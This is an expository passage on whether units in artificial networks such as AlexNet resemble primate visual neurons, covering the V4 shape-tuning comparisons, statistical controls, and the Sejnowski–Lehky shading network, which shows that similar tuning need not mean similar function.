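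A misplaced bar can spoil the measurement, and similar tuning may not mean similar function. Even with good measurements, a researcher can misjudge whether a unit's tuning matches a neuron's, or how easily a match can arise. The AlexNet study by Pospisil and colleagues is a useful case because they scored units and neurons on the same shapes with the same model, and ran several controls.

### The APC model

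In 2001 the physiologists Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor published recordings from 109 V4 neurons in macaques. They showed the animals 362 images, made from 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each. Many of the neurons responded to shapes with a certain curvature at a certain place on the boundary, such as a sharp point at the upper left, and the rest of the outline affected their responses much less.

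The APC (angular position and curvature) model puts this into numbers. It represents a shape as a list of boundary elements. Each element has a curvature c, from −1 for a sharp concavity to 1 for a sharp convexity, and an angular position a around the shape's centre, with 0° at the right and 90° at the top. The predicted response to shape i is

Rᵢ = k × maxⱼ [ exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

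where j runs over the shape's boundary elements. The preferred curvature and angular position are μ_c and μ_a, the widths σ_c and σ_a set how quickly the response falls away from them, and k is a scaling factor. Each exponential is a bell-shaped tuning curve that peaks at 1. The model multiplies the two curves for every element and keeps only the largest product, so a single feature determines the response.

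Take a unit that prefers a sharp point at the upper left, with μ_c = 1, σ_c = 0.39, μ_a = 135°, σ_a = 23° and k = 1:

| Most relevant features of the shape | Curvature curve | Position curve | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp point at 135° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gentle bulge (c = 0.5) at 135° | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Sharp point at 180° | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gentle bulge at 135° and sharp point at 180° | 0.44 and 1 | 1 and 0.15 | 0.44 |

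The APC model takes a list of curvatures and angles as input, so it cannot predict the response to a photograph. AlexNet works directly on pixels, so a unit with APC-like tuning would give physiologists a model of a V4 neuron that they could test on any image.

To score a unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values for each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. That correlation, r, is the unit's APC score. It measures how closely the unit resembles the model, not how closely it resembles a neuron. If a unit and a neuron both fit the same APC model with an r of 0.75, the correlation between them could be anything from 0.125 to 1. If both score 0.48, the median for the V4 neurons, the model leaves 77 per cent of the variance in each unexplained, so the correlation between them could be as low as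 −0.54.

### How AlexNet's units scored

AlexNet has over 1.5 million units, but nearly all of those in its convolutional layers repeat the same filters at different positions. Testing only one copy of each left 22,096 units. This total still counts every filter more than once, for example before and after rectification. It also includes 18,384 units in the last three layers, which are fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

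Conv2-113, a unit in the second convolutional layer, had an r of about 0.78 for a model that responds most to a sharp point at the upper left. All eight shapes that drove the unit hardest had such a point, and none of the eight that drove it least did. FC7-3591, a unit in the second fully connected layer, reached 0.77 and responded most to concavities near the top of a shape. One of the best-fitted V4 neurons scored 0.76. From the second layer onwards, each layer's median score was somewhat higher than the V4 median, and the highest scores were similar to those in V4.

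The raw scores put the neurons at a disadvantage, however, because neurons are noisy and the V4 averages came from only three to five presentations of each shape. Suppose a neuron's true responses have variance 1 across shapes, and each trial adds noise with variance 2. Averaging four trials cuts the noise variance to 0.5, so the measured averages have a total variance of 1.5. Even a perfect model would then correlate with them at only √(1/1.5), or 0.82, and a model that correlates with the true responses at 0.6 would score 0.49.

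Pospisil and colleagues estimated the noise from the variation between repeats and removed its expected effect on the correlation. Before this correction, the typical unit had seemed to fit the model better than the typical neuron. Afterwards it fitted slightly worse, and the V4 median was higher than that of any layer in AlexNet. AlexNet's units still covered most of the range of scores found in V4.

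The comparison also leaves out units with a kurtosis above 42, which the researchers had dropped because their responses were too sparse. A unit that responds to only one of the 362 shapes has a kurtosis of 360, and a unit with all-or-nothing responses must respond to at least nine shapes to stay below the limit. Dropping these units was reasonable because they gave meaningless fits to the APC model. But their sparseness is a real difference from the recorded V4 neurons, and it is extreme in the fifth of AlexNet's units that responded to one shape or none.

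### Shuffled responses and untrained networks

Anyone who tries 65,536 models on a set of numbers will find one that fits a little, even if the numbers are random. To measure this effect, Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the 362 shapes and fitted the model again. They report that 99 per cent of the shuffled units had an r below 0.07, while 99 per cent of the real ones had an r above it. (The figure of 0.07 looks too low. Chance correlations over 362 shapes have a standard deviation of 0.053 for a single fixed model, so the best of thousands should usually exceed 0.07. But even a chance level three times as high would be far below the scores of the well-fitted units.)

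Shuffling the responses rules out little besides noise, because it destroys every regularity in them, including those unrelated to boundary curvature. A unit that responds to edges at one orientation could easily score higher than its shuffled version, since shapes with a point in a certain direction also tend to have edges at certain orientations.

An untrained network is a harder control because it has the same architecture as the trained one, and similar shapes still tend to produce similar responses. In an AlexNet with random weights, 14 per cent of units had an APC score above 0.5, but none reached the upper range of the trained network or of V4. A unit can therefore beat the uncorrected V4 median, which is below 0.5, without any training, and only the scores near the top depend on it.

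Random weights are enough to produce some other kinds of tuning. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* recounts that researchers found units selective for the number of items in an image in a network trained to recognise objects, and that others later found such units in untrained networks. As a control, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly permuted the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and still found units tuned to the number of dots.

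Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found a similar result for faces. They showed pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object to copies of AlexNet with random weights. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to other images with a p-value below 0.001. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer qualified, whereas chance alone would give about 43 at most. The selected units also responded more to faces not used in the selection than to other images. They responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, so a preference for eyes or mouths on their own does not explain the result.

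Baek and colleagues then compared the units' face-selectivity index with published values for 158 face-selective neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the area after V4. There was no significant difference on a test of whether one group tended to score higher, but there was on a test that compares whole distributions. A researcher who used only the first test on a trained network, without the untrained control, might have reported that learning to recognise objects produces face units like those of monkeys.

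A match in an untrained network can still be informative. Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring could give a newborn animal a primitive preference for faces before it has seen any. They attribute this preference to the layered wiring. A claim about what a network learns from training would need a match that random weights cannot produce.

Training on object categories may not be necessary for V4-like shape tuning either. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations* describes a hand-built model that combines end-stopped cells into shape-selective ones. It compares the model with 75 of the same 109 V4 neurons, chosen because their shape preferences were clearest. In *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*, many output units of VisNet, a layered model of the visual pathway, learned to respond to a particular curvature at a particular position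 on an object's boundary. The model V4 cells in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* kept their learned shape preferences when size and position changed, much as real V4 cells do. Several different designs can therefore produce similar tuning, so the tuning alone cannot show that AlexNet's design or training resembles the brain's.

Pospisil and colleagues point to two earlier models of V4 that each capture only half of the behaviour. One uses the strength of the gratings that make up an image but not their phase, so it is fully tolerant of shifts but cannot explain APC-like shape tuning. The other, a shallow network called HMax, had served as a model of curvature tuning but lacks the strong tolerance of AlexNet's deeper layers.

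### When the shapes move

V4 neurons largely keep their shape preferences when the shapes move within the receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues measured this with a translation-invariance index:

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, Cov is the covariance of two such lists, SD is the standard deviation of one, and both sums run over all pairs of positions. With only two positions, TI is the ordinary correlation. With more, pairs of positions where the unit responds strongly count for more. For example, suppose the responses have standard deviations of 10, 10 and 1 at three positions, and the first two positions correlate at 0.9 while the third correlates with neither. The average correlation is 0.3, but TI is 90/120, or 0.75.

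The researchers compared the network's units with 39 V4 neurons from a 2016 study, which had tested each neuron with up to 56 shapes at three to five positions. Only the four deepest layers of AlexNet, from the fifth convolutional layer onwards, had a median translation invariance (TI) close to or above that of V4. Noise also lowers TI, so the researchers simulated noisy recordings from ideal neurons with a TI of 1 and measured how far the index fell. Correcting for noise raised the V4 values modestly and did not change the result.

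In the deep layers, this invariance is mostly learned. Convolution does not guarantee that a unit keeps its order of preference when the shapes move, and pooling helps only with small shifts. In the untrained network, which has the same convolution and pooling, units in the fully connected layers very rarely reached the trained network's median TI for those layers.

Conv2-113 shows why the APC score is not enough to establish a match. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response strength was still 87 per cent of the maximum, but the correlation with its responses at the centre was near zero, which means it was responding to a different set of shapes. At that distance the largest shapes extend three or four pixels beyond the unit's 51-pixel theoretical receptive field, so clipping may explain part of the change. Over the positions where every shape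 fitted inside the field, its TI was 0.70, well below the 0.89 to 0.93 of the APC-like units the study illustrates from the fully connected layers.

Taking both indices together, the unit closest to V4 was FC7-3591, with an APC score of 0.77 and a TI of 0.91. The researchers compared it with a hypothetical best neuron that had an APC score of 0.80 and a TI of 0.97. No single neuron had both scores, because the APC score came from the 109 neurons and the TI from the 39.

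### The same units on photographs

Pospisil and colleagues next took the ten most APC-like units in each layer from the second onwards and searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that excited or suppressed each unit most. They then traced each response back to the pixels that contributed most to it.

The photographs showed that lines at one orientation excited Conv2-113 most, and that texture at roughly right angles to them suppressed it. It had responded to shapes with a point at the upper left because their long edges ran in its preferred orientation. Other APC-like units in the second layer also responded to lines and textures, such as the pattern on a bedspread, as strongly as to the outlines of objects. The APC model describes such a unit's responses to the 362 shapes well, but not its responses to photographs.

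Units in the third to fifth layers more often responded to actual boundaries. One preferred the rounded lower edges of light objects, particularly dogs' paws. Another preferred points at the tops of objects, such as wolves' ears and steeples. Several responded to whole circles, including one that preferred vehicle wheels. Their APC scores were also good, although the position part of the model contributed little. Unit Conv3-334, with a score of 0.73, had a σ_a of 171°, the largest value the fit allowed. With a tuning curve that wide, a feature on the opposite side of the shape still gives 57 per cent of the maximum response, so the unit shows hardly any preference for angular position, one of the two properties the model is named for.

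In the fully connected layers, the photographs that a unit responded to most strongly had much more in common than a boundary. FC7-3591, the unit with the best pair of scores, responded most to starfish and to upright ears like a rabbit's. Each of the final units represents one category, and the most APC-like of them included the units for red wolves and ping-pong balls.

Response size followed the same trend. For the ten most APC-like units in a layer, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in the second to fourth layers, four to five times the response in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times in the last. Some gap is inevitable, because the researchers took the best of 50,000 photographs but of only 362 shapes. In the convolutional layers, they also searched every position in each photograph. The search was therefore larger in the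 early layers, where the ratio is smaller, so its size cannot explain why the ratio grows with depth.

Pospisil and colleagues concluded that boundary shape is only part of what drives the fully connected units, and that the third to fifth layers offer the best working models of V4. The highest-scoring unit is therefore not among those they recommend most. The dog-paw and wolf-ear units led them to ask whether V4 neurons that seem to encode curvature are also selective for the texture or colour of particular objects. Nobody can yet check this, because the animals in these experiments saw only the artificial shapes.

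### The best unit or the whole population

A statement such as "AlexNet has V4-like units" can mean either that, for a given neuron, a search through the network finds a unit that responds similarly, or that the units of a layer, taken together, have the same spread of properties as the neurons of a brain area. The first claim is much easier to satisfy.

*Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons* (Arend, Han and colleagues, 2018) reports many one-to-one matches between units and neurons. A search for such matches will find some that look good even among unrelated units, because it selects those that match best by chance. The table gives the approximate correlation to expect between a neuron and the best match among many units whose responses are independent random numbers.

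| Images shown | Best of 100 units | Best of 22,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 56 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 362 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Real units are not independent, and AlexNet's 22,096 units include the same filters several times, so the true inflation is smaller. The usual remedy is to pick the unit on one set of images and score it on another. A unit that matched only by chance then scores about zero. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses this method on language models, matching each target to its most correlated unit on one set of stimuli and computing the score on held-out stimuli.

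Pospisil and colleagues took the same precaution when they searched AlexNet for the best match to each V4 neuron. They chose the unit on a random four-fifths of the data, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this 50 times. They fitted the APC model in the same way. The APC model predicted 56 of the 109 neurons better and an AlexNet unit predicted the other 53 better, but the difference was significant for only 21 neurons, split 11 to 10. So the best of 22,096 units did no better on average than a formula with five parameters. The units and the APC model also explained mostly the same part of the responses. When they removed what the APC model explained, the best unit's median correlation with the remainder was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the APC model on the full responses.

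Testing on held-out images removes lucky matches, but a large and varied network still has an advantage. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, illustrate this with three small networks. Network X has three units, network Y has three completely different ones, and network Z has all six. If each unit in X and Y is paired with its best match in Z, both networks match Z perfectly, although they have nothing in common. Z's extra units never lower its score. When V4 neurons were matched with units in AlexNet, at least 21,987 of the network's units went unused, and the matches could come from any layer.

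Khosla and Williams propose a score that includes every unit in both networks. Each network has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its units, and the method pairs weight in one network with weight in the other to maximize the average correlation. Each unit in X has a weight of 1/3 and each unit in Z has 1/6. A unit in X can therefore pair only half its weight with its twin in Z and must pair the rest with units it does not resemble. The score is 0.5, whichever network comes first.

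The choice of measure can change the result. Khosla and Williams compared four networks with brain scans of people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. With regression, which predicts each point in the brain from a weighted sum of many units, convolutional networks and transformers scored about equally in three visual pathways. The stricter score favoured convolutional networks in the pathway associated with recognising objects. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that models predict neurons much better than neurons predict models, a difference that testing in only one direction misses.

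The reviewers of the V4 study asked for more attention to distributions, which can be compared using the published curves of APC scores and TI by layer. No layer stands out in these curves as AlexNet's V4. The layers whose invariance is closest to V4's are mostly the fully connected ones, where units respond poorly to shapes. Kong and colleagues took the same approach more formally in their study of spatial frequency, comparing random samples of units with V1 neurons.

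Comparing distributions one property at a time can show an exact match even when no unit resembles any neuron. Suppose half the neurons in an area score high on both APC and TI and the other half score low on both, while half the units in a layer score high only on APC and the other half only on TI. Each index has the same distribution in the units as in the neurons, but no unit has the same combination of scores as any neuron. Researchers therefore have to compare the properties jointly, which is hard when the data for each index come from different neurons, as they do in V4.

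Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another, after correcting both comparisons for noise. They report that some models already reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between animals on common tests of IT, but fall far short in other areas, such as the dorsomedial frontal cortex. This standard is a clear improvement on comparing models only with one another, but it is easy to pass when there are few animals. Three monkeys give three brain-to-brain differences and three model-to-brain ones, and an exact two-sided rank test on three against three cannot give a p-value below 0.1. Even a very poor model would pass that part of the test, so only Feather and colleagues' second requirement, that the model's differences should not be systematically larger,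 could rule it out.

### Whether the result was to be expected

The reviewers of the V4 study, whose comments *eLife* published alongside it, considered the analysis solid but wrote that the study "has to work out the way that it did". Evolution shaped the primate visual system on natural scenes, and engineers trained AlexNet on photographs of them, so it is unsurprising if both represent the borders of objects. The reviewers added that convolutional networks are position-invariant by design.

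Pospisil and colleagues replied that the two systems have very different histories. The monkeys grew up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. AlexNet has no feedback from later layers, never handles an object, and received no information in training about where the boundaries were. Its invariance appeared only with training. Earlier researchers had justified fitting each neuron with a weighted sum of many units partly by arguing that one-to-one matches were unlikely. If AlexNet had shown no V4-like tuning, critics could have called that unsurprising too, given the differences.

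The reply about invariance is the strongest, because results from the untrained network support it directly. The point about different images is weaker, since an animal colony and a collection of photographs both contain solid objects with edges. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that the statistics of object boundaries may be similar across many kinds of input and useful for many tasks. If so, many trained networks should develop curvature tuning, and finding it in AlexNet tells us more about images than about whether AlexNet and V4 compute curvature in the same way. They tested only one trained network, so they cannot tell from their data how common such tuning is.

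A recent theory turns the reviewers' intuition into theorems. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so networks that solve it must come to resemble each other, even in their individual units. Their proof for rectified networks depends on the kink that rectification puts in each unit's response at zero. Suppose that the weighted sums in one network are a linear function of those in another, both before and after a rectification step. Mixing the units together would put the kinks in the wrong places, so each unit that the task depends on must be a rescaled copy of a unit in the other network. In that case

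share of units that match ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of the same design would need there to solve the task. If a layer has 256 units and the task needs at least 64, the theorem guarantees a match for only a quarter of them.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks agree at the output, their earlier layers agree too, provided that the networks have no redundant units and that training avoids certain exceptional settings of the weights. They conclude that the similarities between networks and brains are probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but they leave open whether real brains and trained networks meet these conditions. The theorems also assume that the two networks already agree on a shared output, whereas AlexNet only names the object in a photograph and a macaque uses its vision for much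 else.

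## Why similar tuning does not settle function

Even a specific match between the tuning of a unit and a neuron does not show that they have similar functions. For example, in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a small network to infer a surface's curvature from its shading. Many of its units came to resemble the cells in visual cortex that physiologists usually describe as bar or edge detectors, although the training images contained only smooth shading.

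In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) explain why they built their network. Since Hubel and Wiesel's experiments, most researchers had assumed that oriented cells detect object boundaries. But boundaries are rare in images, whereas most cells in visual cortex respond best to bars and edges. The same cells respond more weakly to texture and luminance gradients, and Sejnowski and Lehky wondered whether these weaker responses might be useful too.

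### Curvature from shading

A surface can curve by different amounts in different directions. A log is straight along its length but curved across it. The largest and smallest curvatures at a point are called the principal curvatures, and their directions are at right angles. The network had to recover both values and their orientation from a small patch of an image, whatever the direction of the light and wherever the centre of the surface lay within the patch.

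But shading depends on the light as well as the shape. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light squarely, and its brightness falls with the cosine of the angle as it turns away. The table covers a horizontal ridge with a parabolic cross-section, whose top curves like a circle with a radius of five pixels, and a groove with the same shape turned inside out. It shows how the earlier edge filter (−1, 0, 1) and bar filter (−1, 2, −1), with weights listed from bottom to top, respond at the top of the ridge and the bottom of the groove.

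| Surface | Direction of light | Edge filter | Bar filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Straight ahead | 0 | 0.039 |
| Ridge | 30° above | 0.196 | 0.034 |
| Ridge | 30° below | −0.196 | 0.034 |
| Groove | 30° above | −0.196 | 0.034 |

Moving the light from above to below reverses the edge filter's response but leaves the bar filter's unchanged. The last two rows match because a ridge with light from below and a groove with light from above produce exactly the same image. No network could tell them apart without an assumption about the light. Sejnowski and Lehky assumed that it always came from above, and mentioned some evidence that human vision relies on the same assumption. They also gave both principal curvatures the same sign, which allows bumps and bowls but not saddles.

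With the light above, the bar filter can help distinguish a ridge from a groove if it is applied at several positions. Its response is 0.032 two pixels above the top of the ridge and almost 0 two pixels below the top. For the groove, the pattern is reversed.

The network had three layers. The 122 input units formed two overlapping hexagonal grids of 61, and each had a round receptive field with an opposing centre and surround, like the retinal cells that Kuffler mapped. Light at the centre excited the units in one grid and inhibited those in the other. Such a field works like a round version of the bar filter, so the unit's response changes little when the direction of the light changes.

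The network had 27 hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. They connected to 24 output units, arranged in four rows and six columns. Each column had a different preferred orientation. Two rows were for the larger principal curvature and two for the smaller, with one row in each pair for convex surfaces and one for concave. A single output unit's response was ambiguous, because many combinations of curvature and orientation could produce it. The output units specified curvature and orientation jointly, much as the eye's three types of colour receptor specify colour.

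Sejnowski and Lehky chose the receptive fields of the input units and the desired responses of the output units, but not the weights of the hidden units. They started these weights at small random values and trained them by back-propagation, which works backwards from the output errors to adjust each weight. The training set was 2,000 images of matte, parabolic surfaces that varied in curvature, orientation, position and lighting. After about 40,000 presentations, or about 20 per image, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. The network also did well on new images.

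### What the units looked like

Most of the hidden units developed oriented receptive fields with excitatory and inhibitory regions, like those of simple cells. A few developed round fields. A physiologist who saw only the receptive fields would probably have concluded that most of the units detected bars or edges.

Their outgoing weights suggested three other roles. The effect of some units on an output unit depended on the orientation it represented but hardly on the curvature, so they provided information about the direction in which the surface curved most. For others, the reverse was true. One, for example, strongly inhibited the outputs for convex surfaces at every orientation, so it helped to tell convex from concave. The round units distinguished the larger principal curvature from the smaller one and seemed to carry information about their ratio.

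The same three classes appeared every time Sejnowski and Lehky retrained the network from new random weights. However, some receptive fields were irregular, and groups of units may have worked together in ways that were not visible in single units. The network needed only about 20 hidden units to reach its best performance. The surplus units developed no pattern of connections, and removing them made no difference.

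Sejnowski and Lehky then probed the output units with bars of varying position, orientation, width and length. Every output unit had the properties of an end-stopped complex cell. It was tuned to orientation, responded uniformly to its best bar across its whole receptive field, and responded much less when the bar was too long. Its response was uniform, unlike that of the hidden units, because it combined hidden units with the same preferred orientation but different phases.

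The output units are a clearer counterexample than the hidden units, because the designers fixed each output unit's role before training, whereas a hidden unit's role has to be inferred from its weights. A physiologist who recorded an output unit's responses to bars would have seen a typical end-stopped cell, with no sign that it represented curvature. Part of this resemblance was built in, since the desired outputs already varied with orientation. But Sejnowski and Lehky did not train the network to produce end-stopping, or hidden units that resembled simple cells.

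### One filter, two stimuli

Simple arithmetic shows why a unit for shading can look like a bar detector. Apply the bar filter, (−1, 2, −1), to a thin bar and to a smooth rise and fall in brightness:

| Stimulus | Brightness | Response at centre | Responses at the three middle pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin bar | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | −1, 2, −1 |
| Smooth profile | 0, 3, 4, 3, 0 | −3 + 8 − 3 = 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

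The filter gives 2 at the centre of both the thin bar and the smooth profile. If the contrast doubles, both responses double to 4, so a tuning curve for contrast would not distinguish them either. A researcher who used only thin bars would call the unit a bar detector, and one who used only smooth profiles might call it a curvature detector. The responses of neighbouring units do distinguish the two stimuli. The smooth profile is a parabola, so the filter gives the same response at all three middle pixels, whereas its response to the bar is positive at the centre and negative on either side.

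Someone who thinks the unit is a bar detector could object that the smooth profile needed four times the peak brightness to match the response to the bar. The gap is much larger for the ridge, which gave a response of 0.034. A bar of brightness 1 gives 2, about 60 times as much. A small negative bias would remove the response to the ridge. A broader filter would narrow the gap, as it did for the ramp, but many cells would still respond more to bars.

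The strength of a response may matter in the brain, where noise could mask a weak one. In a network without noise, a later unit can make up for a weak response with a large weight, so a unit's strongest response need not be the one the network relies on. How often a stimulus occurs also matters, as Sejnowski and Lehky point out. If boundaries are rare, an oriented cell spends much of its time responding weakly to something else.

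### The projective field

To find out what a unit is for, Lehky and Sejnowski proposed looking at its projective field, the pattern of connections through which it affects later stages. Suppose that two hidden units, A and B, have identical incoming weights but connect to four output units as follows:

| Output unit | Weight from A | Weight from B |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, vertical | 1 | 1 |
| Convex, horizontal | −1 | 1 |
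| Concave, vertical | 1 | −1 |
| Concave, horizontal | −1 | −1 |

Units A and B respond identically to every image, so testing them with bars, gratings or photographs could not reveal a difference between them. But A helps the network distinguish vertical from horizontal curvature, while B helps it distinguish convex from concave.

This method worked in the shading network because its designers knew what each output unit stood for. A physiologist who traces a cortical neuron's connections usually reaches other neurons whose function is just as uncertain. Almost two decades later, *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience* (van Hemmen and Sejnowski, 2006) still listed the projective fields of cortical neurons as an open problem.

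In a deep network, a unit's projective field extends beyond its direct connections. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) cites a car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. Wheels excite the detector in the lower part of its receptive field and inhibit it in the upper part, while windows do the opposite. A wheel unit therefore raises or lowers the car detector's activity depending on where the wheel is, even if the unit's tuning to wheels is the same everywhere.

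Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured such effects in ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. They calculated each unit's contribution to the score of the network's top category. In its simplest form, a contribution is the unit's response multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with that response. A strongly active unit can therefore have a contribution that is near zero or negative. Melander and colleagues used a more stable version that sums these effects over ten steps from a baseline image to the actual photograph.

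They applied this to 50,000 photographs and added up the contributions within each feature map. In every layer they examined, fewer maps contributed substantially than were active. In early layers, maps with large positive contributions at some places in the image tended to have large negative contributions at others, but this link weakened in later layers. An early filter for edges or textures may thus count for the chosen category in one part of a photograph and against it in another, so even "detects edges in order to recognise objects" is too simple a description of its function.

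A unit's contributions along different paths can also cancel. Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units to recognise handwritten digits. They picked out a first-layer unit that responded strongly to images of the digit 3 but had little net effect on the score for 3. They traced all 16,384 (128 × 128) paths from that unit through the next two layers to the score. Many paths had strong effects, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. The same unit had a large positive effect on the score for 9 and a large negative effect on the score for 8. Because they selected this unit for its mismatch between activity and effect, this example shows that cancellation occurs but not how common it is.

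In language models, it can be easier to compare a unit's incoming and outgoing weights directly, because many units read from and write to the same list of numbers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies units by this comparison. A unit strengthens the pattern it detects if its outgoing weights point in the same direction as its incoming weights, and weakens the pattern if they point in the opposite direction. Two units with the same tuning could therefore have opposite effects.

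### Same tuning, different output

The shading network is a single case. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied the relation between responses and function mathematically, using two-layer networks without rectification. The basic point fits into three small networks, each with inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output:

| Network | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Outgoing weights | Output |
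|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x₁ | x₂ | 1, 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| Q | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1, 0 | x₁ + x₂ |
| R | x₁ | x₂ | 1, −1 | x₁ − x₂ |

P and Q compute the same output, but no hidden unit in P has the same tuning as any hidden unit in Q. P and R have identical hidden units but compute different outputs.

Braun and colleagues worked out every combination of weights that solves a given task in such networks. Most of these solutions leave the hidden layer almost unconstrained. In one example, they chose weights that solved the task perfectly and arranged the hidden responses to a set of items in the shape of an elephant. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the task and the training data determine how similar any two items are in the hidden layer. Even then, rotating the hidden responses changes the tuning of individual units without changing these similarities or the output.

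They also found that the need to resist noise in the weights pushed networks towards these more constrained solutions, while the need to perform well on new data or resist noise in the input did not. This could matter for brains if their connections fluctuate. Simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same principles.

Rectification limits this freedom to mix units, so two rectified networks that do the same job may have to share some of them, as Yamins and Nayebi proved. But this constrains only pairs like P and Q. The pair that matters for an argument from tuning to function is P and R, and rectification still allows such pairs because changing a unit's outgoing weights does not affect its tuning.

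*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that if two networks' representations are fully similar, in the sense that they preserve the same information about the input, the networks are also functionally similar for every task whose answer the input determines. This seems to contradict the claim that similar tuning does not settle function, mostly because "functional" here refers to which answers can be calculated from the hidden units rather than which answer the network computes. Networks P and R are functionally similar in this sense, because both the sum and the difference can be calculated from either network's hidden units, but they compute different answers.

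### Four meanings of "encodes"

Saying that a unit encodes X could mean that the unit responds to X, that it carries information about X, that the network uses it for X, or that training shaped it for X. These claims need different evidence.

A tuning curve can show that a unit responds to X, but whether the unit's response carries information about X also depends on what other images could occur. If every image is either blank or a thin bar, a response of 2 from the bar filter means that a bar is present. If half the images are thin bars and half are the smooth profile, the response at the centre is always 2, so it gives no information about which is present. The filter responds to bars equally strongly in both cases.

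A unit can also carry information that the network doesn't use. The second hidden unit in network Q carries the difference between the two inputs, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it doesn't affect the output. To show that a network uses a unit for a particular purpose, a researcher has to trace the unit's effects on the output, or silence the unit and measure what the network then does worse (ablation).

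The fourth claim is that, during training, the unit's weights changed in a certain way because this reduced errors that involved X. A network's current weights do not record this, so the evidence has to come from the training images and the task, or from comparisons with networks trained differently. Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in untrained networks, where no training had shaped the units' tuning. If someone then trained only a final layer to detect faces from these units' responses, the network would use the units to detect faces, but their tuning would still not be a result of training.

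For the hidden units that the shading network needed, the answers for bars and for curvature come apart:

| Claim | Bars | Surface curvature |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to it | Yes | Yes |
| The unit carries information about it | Yes, for suitable sets of images | Yes, together with other units |
| The network uses the unit for it | No | Yes |
| Training shaped the unit for it | No | Yes |

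Probing with controlled stimuli mainly gives evidence for the first two rows. Entezari and Bair, for instance, suggest that AlexNet's blur-boundary units could help to find a sharply focused bird. This claim about use is a reasonable guess from the tuning, but confirming it would take evidence about how later layers use those units.

### From the network to the cortex

Sejnowski and Lehky concluded only that detecting the outlines of objects "is not the only possible function" of simple cells in the brain. One counterexample is enough to establish this, but it is much weaker evidence that cortical cells compute curvature, because inferring curvature from bar-like tuning has the same weakness as inferring edge detection from it. Oriented filters also appear in networks trained to classify photographs and in the network that Lee and colleagues trained without labels, so this tuning is weak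 evidence of which task produced it.

The network was also far simpler than any part of the cortex. It had 173 units, and its input was one small patch of surface in isolation, which Sejnowski and Lehky compare to looking at the world through a long tube. It was trained on one family of smooth, matte surfaces under restricted lighting. Its output units for convex and concave curvature had preferred values so far apart that their tuning curves did not overlap, so the network represented the amount of curvature poorly. Real cells also receive images with both shading and sharp edges, and the same cell could contribute to the analysis of both.

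Experiments show that people can judge the slant of a surface from its shading. Sejnowski and Lehky thought this greatly strengthened the case for curvature cells, but the brain could extract shape from shading at a stage well beyond the simple cells of V1.

Later models have made it more plausible that local measurements support the perception of shape. *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* describes a neural model that estimates surface curvature separately in each receptive field, building on properties of shading that do not depend on the lighting. *How Interactions Between Shading and Color Inform Object and Scene Understanding* (Zucker, 2019) bases the recovery of shape on "visual flows", a mathematical abstraction of how visual cortex represents information. However, neither paper identifies neurons that contribute to shape perception in this way.

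Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing simple and complex cells with shaded surfaces. In V1, a positive result would reveal little about a cell's function, since an ordinary edge detector would also respond to shading. Later areas offer a better test, because cells that signal shape should respond similarly when only the light moves, as the network's output units had to. In *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009) showed monkeys eight solid shapes lit from four directions. V4 neurons were broadly selective for shape, but also for the direction of the light. Srinath and colleagues later confirmed the shape selectivity with other methods. Neurons that were more selective for shape tended to be more selective for light direction, so a single neuron's response could change with either the shape or the light.

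## Testing what a unit contributes by removing it

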